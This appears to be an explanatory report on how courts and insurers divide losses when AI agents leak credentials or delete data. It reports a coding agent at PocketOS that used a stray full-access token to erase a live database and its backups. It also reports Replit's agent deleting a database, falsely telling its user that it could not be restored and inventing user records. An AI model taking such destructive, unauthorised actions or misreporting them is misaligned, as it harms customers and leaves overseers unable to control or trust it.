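Most disputes over a leaked credential would require a court to divide the loss between companies, unlike the two lawsuits against OpenAI. A 2026 accident at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses, shows how many companies can contribute to one failure. An AI agent deleted data, rather than leaking it, using a credential that nobody had meant it to use.

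### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When the agent ran into a credential that didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. One command erased the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

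The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. On Saturday, customers arrived at rental businesses to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that on Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the missing data, about 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, got in touch.

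| Party | What it could have done | Its response | What it bore |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Used a narrower token, kept it out of the agent's reach, held a recent backup elsewhere | Blamed Cursor and Railway, and contacted lawyers | A weekend's disruption and repair work |
| Anysphere, which makes Cursor | Required approval before a destructive command | None in Leib's report | No known payment |
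| Railway | Delayed the deletion, made the token's powers clear | Blamed a "rogue customer AI", and changed its software | The recovery work |
| Anthropic, which trained the model | Made the model more likely to stop and ask | None in Leib's report | No known payment |
| The rental businesses | Very little | Worked by hand | Missing bookings for a weekend |

Crane says that customers could not limit Railway's tokens. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest access available. He concedes that the widest kind was the easiest to create. Crane seems to be wrong that no narrower token existed, but he has a point, because Abdelwahab describes no token limited to particular operations, apart from logins for third-party apps. A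 token for managing the live site's domains might therefore still have been able to delete its database.

Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the route the agent used did not. A week later, Railway (2026) announced that it had added the same delay to that route so that an "overeager agent" could not destroy data in a single step. American courts generally don't let a claimant use a later repair to prove carelessness. That rule doesn't cover the dashboard's delay, which existed before the accident and suggests that Railway knew about the danger and had a practical remedy.

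Anysphere's share would depend on whether PocketOS had switched on Auto-Run, a Cursor setting that Crane does not mention. A reply in *Critical incident*, a Cursor forum thread about a different deletion, explains that Cursor's protection for outside files does not cover terminal commands, and that the agent runs these commands without asking when Auto-Run is on. If PocketOS had switched Auto-Run on, it accepted much of this risk itself. If the setting was off and the command ran anyway, Anysphere's share would be much larger.

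No lawsuit appears to have followed, probably because the data came back. The same was true of Replit's 2025 accident, in which its agent deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Replit also supplied the database, so it couldn't blame another host. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones, according to Fortune (2025). He also promised Lemkin a refund, NDTV reports. A refund is a cheap way to settle a case in which the customer recovers his data, but a secret stays exposed once a stranger has copied it.

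### One payment, then a second argument

Suppose a court finds that the retailer, its builder and its vendor were all careless and all contributed to the customers' $300,000 loss. Under comparative fault, the court gives each party a percentage of the blame. If it assigns 40% to the retailer as deployer, 45% to the builder and 15% to the vendor, their shares are $120,000, $135,000 and $45,000.

These shares do not necessarily limit what the customers can collect from each company. Under joint liability, they can collect the whole loss from any one of the wrongdoers. A company that pays more than its share can then seek the excess from the others through a claim for contribution or, in California, partial equitable indemnity.

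California adopted this system in a case about a teenager who was paralysed in a motorcycle race. The organiser argued that the boy's parents were also at fault and that it should pay only for its own share. Tobriner (1978), writing for the state's highest court in *American Motorcycle Assn. v. Superior Court*, refused to reduce what the organiser owed the boy. He reasoned that if each wrongdoer owed only its own share, an innocent claimant would lose part of the compensation when one of them had no money. But he let the organiser claim a contribution from the parents in the same lawsuit, even though the boy had not sued them.

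California voters narrowed the rule in 1986. Under Civil Code section 1431.2, each defendant in a case about injury or property damage pays only its own share of non-economic harm, such as distress. Defendants remain jointly liable for economic damages, meaning objectively verifiable financial losses. The customers' $300,000 is all economic loss, so if they have a valid negligence claim, they can collect all of it from the retailer. If $50,000 were for distress and the section applied, the retailer would owe only $20,000 of that part, and the customers would have to seek the other $30,000 from the builder and vendor.

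In some other states, the customers would recover much less from the retailer. Florida has largely abolished joint liability in negligence cases, and Texas generally applies it only to defendants who bear more than half the responsibility. In either state, a retailer 40% at fault would normally owe $120,000. Customers who could not sue the builder or the vendor would lose the rest.

The Supreme Court of California has explained that when one defendant settles, its payment reduces what the others owe the claimant. If the vendor settled for $30,000, the retailer and builder would owe the remaining $270,000, which is $15,000 more than their combined shares. They could not recover that $15,000 from the vendor if a judge found that it had settled in good faith.

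A court can divide a loss between parties that are liable for different reasons. In a case about a broken shopping cart, the Supreme Court of California held that a court could compare a supermarket's negligence with the responsibility of a manufacturer that was strictly liable. The trial judge had divided the damages equally. A vendor that was strictly liable for a defective filter could therefore argue that the retailer's carelessness was the larger cause.

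### What the retailer can get back

If the customers sue only the retailer, it pays them $300,000 and then seeks $135,000 from the builder and $45,000 from the vendor. In California, the retailer must first show that each was also liable to the customers. Equitable indemnity is available only among parties jointly liable for the claimant's injury, and it normally requires a basis for holding the other party liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence (*Stop Loss Ins. v. Brown & Toland*). In *Weseloh v. K.L. Wessel Construction*, a general contractor's indemnity claim against design engineers failed because the engineers had owed the property owner no duty of care.

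This is a serious problem for the retailer because its customers' losses are purely financial. If the builder owed the customers no duty to prevent such losses, the retailer cannot recover the builder's 45% share through a claim for indemnity. The retailer would also like to defend itself against the customers by arguing that negligence law does not cover their losses, but to claim against the builder it has to argue that the customers could have sued the builder in negligence for the same losses.

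Whether the retailer can recover from the builder may also depend on why the retailer had to pay. Duane Morris' *Tort-Based Indemnity/Contribution Remedies Not Available to Shift Contract Damages* (2015) describes a supplier that had to replace concrete that did not meet the terms of its contract. A California appeals court would not let the supplier use equitable indemnity or contribution to pass the cost to an engineer. If the retailer owed its customers compensation only because it had promised in its terms of sale to keep their data safe, the builder could cite that ruling. The retailer would then have to rely on the promises in its contract with the builder.

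The table shows how $300,000 in customers' claims could be divided in California after the retailer has paid them. It assumes that the contracts' liability caps, $150,000 for the builder and $48,000 for the vendor, apply to these claims.

| Situation | Builder pays | Vendor pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three were liable to the customers and can pay | $135,000 | $45,000 | $120,000 |
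| The builder is insolvent | $0 | $48,000 | $252,000 |
| The vendor owed the customers no duty | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 |
| Neither supplier owed them a duty or broke a contract | $0 | $0 | $300,000 |

If the builder is insolvent, California courts divide its share between the other two in proportion to their fault. The vendor's share would rise to about $82,000, but its cap would limit that to $48,000. If only the retailer and builder were legally at fault, the builder's share would rise to about $159,000, which its cap would limit to $150,000.

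In the first row, neither supplier's share reaches its cap. But the retailer also has $300,000 in losses of its own, and a claim for those draws on the same caps. Together the caps limit its total recovery to $198,000, and other clauses in its contracts could reduce that further. Secure Agentics recounts a conversation with a chief executive who assumed he could pursue the model provider if its model went wrong. He would probably have recovered less than he expected.

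### Which records settle the shares?

A judge or jury has no formula for choosing between 40% and 45% fault, so the percentages depend heavily on what each company can prove. Several kinds of records matter in the retailer's case.

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Dated versions of the prompt | Whether the rule about keys was there, and who last changed it |
| Permission settings | Who gave the agent the key, and what the key opened |
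| Tool logs | What the agent read and posted, and in what order |
| Key access logs | When and where someone used the key, and which files they took |
| Warnings and replies | What each company knew, and who rejected a safer design |

The key's permission settings could affect how the loss is divided more than the prompt would. If the builder asked for a key to the order files and the retailer issued one for the whole account, the retailer would deserve more of the blame for the cloud charges. The builder would deserve more if it asked for full access because that was quicker.

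Logs of the key's use are the best evidence of whether the agent's post caused the loss. Suppose the agent posted the key at 2 p.m. on 3 February, but the log shows that a stranger had been using it since the morning of 1 February. The stranger must have obtained it some other way, possibly through a breach at a company that stores keys. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) disclosed such a breach at Railway in October 2026, in which an attacker decrypted stored variables, the settings where customers often keep their keys, from as many as 100,000 customer workspaces. A business whose key was both in its agent's post and in a set of stolen variables would need the times and network addresses in its logs to tell the two leaks apart.

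A single party rarely has all of these records. The retailer may have the prompt, the vendor the tool logs, and the cloud company the record of who used the key. Each may delete its logs after a few weeks, so as soon as the retailer discovers a leak, it should ask the others in writing to keep theirs.

### Why an agent's confession proves little

The agent's explanation of the deletion is much weaker evidence than it looks. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it answered that it had guessed when it should have checked, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this as a written confession, as did most of the news coverage.

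A language model asked about its earlier conduct writes a plausible answer from the text in its context. If that text includes the command it ran and the rules it had, the answer can be accurate about those. But the model has no separate record of why it chose the command, and "I guessed" is an explanation it produced afterwards. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) points out that a model may also describe its capabilities differently each time someone asks the same question.

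The questioner also influences the agent's answer. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin berated Replit's agent and told it to write an apology to the company's support staff. An agent under that sort of pressure tends to give the admission its user wants. Replit's agent said it had "panicked". Few lawyers would want to rely on its account, since it also falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore his database and, according to Secure Agentics, had filled a table with 4,000 rows of invented users.

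Crane's own post gives a better reason for doubt. The rule the agent quoted prohibited running destructive "git commands" unless asked, but the agent deleted the database by sending a request to Railway, which is not a Git command. The agent reasoned that deleting a database was worse than anything the rule mentioned, and a sensible person would agree. Still, Anysphere could argue that the agent confessed to breaking a rule that did not cover what it did. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be cautious about the details because some came from the chatbot.

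The retailer faces the same risk. If someone asks its agent why it posted the key, the agent may well reply that it ignored its instruction never to reveal one. Suppose an employee of the retailer had accidentally deleted that instruction from the prompt a week earlier. The agent's answer would suggest that the model or the builder was at fault, but the dated copies of the prompt would be evidence against the retailer.

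An agent's confession probably doesn't bind the company that deployed it. Under US federal rules, an employee's statement about their job can be used against the employer, but that rule applies to statements by people. A court would treat the confession as machine output and ask how reliable it is. Reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted is somewhat better evidence, and the log of the command it ran is better still.

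### Which policy would pay?

The actuary James Li describes a case much like the retailer's in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for the Casualty Actuarial Society. An agent accidentally leaks its workspace credentials while using an outside service, exposing internal documents. Li classes this as a loss for cyber insurance. When an agent sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person, he classes the loss under errors and omissions (professional liability) insurance.

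In the retailer's case, the builder and vendor may share the blame, and their insurers may share the cost. Li's account is too simple for this case. He says the legal principle is not in serious dispute, because agents are tools and the law attributes their actions to their owners. He is more convincing when he says that agents' thin records and inconsistent behaviour make it hard for an insurer to work out what happened or what to charge.

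A typical cyber policy pays for investigating a breach, notifying customers and defending against their claims. Those costs make up $510,000 of the retailer's $600,000 loss. Coverage for the other $90,000, in cloud charges, is less certain. Some policies cover fraudulent use of the policyholder's computing services, often up to a lower limit, and others do not mention it. If the retailer had a $1 million policy with a $25,000 deductible and no coverage for cloud charges, the insurer would pay $485,000 and the retailer would bear $115,000.

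The insurer might object that nobody broke in, because the retailer's own agent published the key. The retailer could answer that the stranger's use of the key was unauthorised access, which most cyber policies cover. Some insurers have tried to remove this doubt. Coalition, an American cyber insurer, introduced wording in 2024 that treats a security failure caused by AI as a covered event.

A company's answers on its insurance application may cause it more trouble than the wording of the policy. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, International Control Services, had allegedly misstated how it used multi-factor authentication. The customer agreed to give up the policy. A retailer could lose its cover in the same way if it told its insurer that it kept all its keys in a secure vault when its agent could read one in a log.

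Fault still matters after the insurer pays, because the insurer can normally take over the retailer's claims against the builder and vendor. It gets no better rights than the retailer had, so the same liability caps apply. If the retailer agreed in its contract that its insurer would not pursue the vendor, the insurer may have no claim against the vendor.

The builder would turn to its professional liability policy, which covers claims of careless work. These policies usually pay only if the customer makes its claim while the policy is in force, so a builder that let its policy lapse after finishing the project may be uninsured. Many also exclude liability that exists only because the builder promised more than the law requires, and the builder's promise that the agent will disclose no credentials may fall under that exclusion. A retailer that negotiates for the promise should therefore check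 that the builder's insurer will cover a breach of it, particularly if the builder could not pay $600,000 itself.

General liability insurance, which most businesses carry, is the least likely to pay. It mainly covers injury and physical damage, and the standard American form does not count electronic data as tangible property. It also covers some invasions of privacy through publication. In *Travelers v. Portal Healthcare Solutions* (2016), a federal appeals court made an insurer defend a company that had left patients' records where anyone could find them online. The retailer would have a weaker argument for coverage because its agent published a key rather than the records. Since 2014, many insurers have also added an exclusion for the disclosure of confidential information.

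### Exclusions for AI, and cover for agents

In January 2026, three new exclusions for generative AI took effect in American general liability insurance. They were written by Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many insurers. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and invasions of privacy that arise from generative AI. Another removes cover only for invasions of privacy and similar wrongs, and the third applies to claims over finished products and completed work. Insurers can choose whether to use them, so which exclusions apply to a business, if any, depends on its own policy.

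These exclusions change little for a leak that causes only financial loss, since the ordinary policy probably wouldn't have paid anyway. They matter more if a leaked credential leads to physical harm. For example, a stranger could use one to switch off customers' heating, causing their pipes to burst. A business whose policy had no data exclusion might have expected its insurer to pay for the damage, but the AI exclusion could remove that cover.

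An exclusion in the builder's professional liability policy would be worse. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted one that applies to almost any actual or alleged use of AI. A policy with that wording would exclude most of the work of a contractor who builds agents. The retailer cannot see this from a certificate that lists only the insurer and the limit, so it should also ask for the policy's exclusions.

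Other companies now sell the cover that these exclusions remove. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI that performs worse than expected. Armilla said at launch that a policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Such a policy might not cover leaked credentials, because an agent that leaks a key from one log in every thousand may have done so since it was deployed, without any decline in performance. The buyer would need a policy that explicitly covered disclosure, whatever the agent's earlier record.

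The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for agents with a security standard and audits against it. This partly solves Li's problem, because an insurer that has tested an agent and required good logs knows more about what it is covering. But many customers could still suffer a loss at once. If an insurer covered 1,000 retailers that used the same vendor, and one faulty update caused 10% of them to suffer a $600,000 leak, their losses would total $60 million. Premiums of $8,000 each would have brought in only $8 million. Insurers can protect themselves with lower limits, higher prices or reinsurance, but the cover a small retailer can afford may then be not much larger than its vendor's liability cap.
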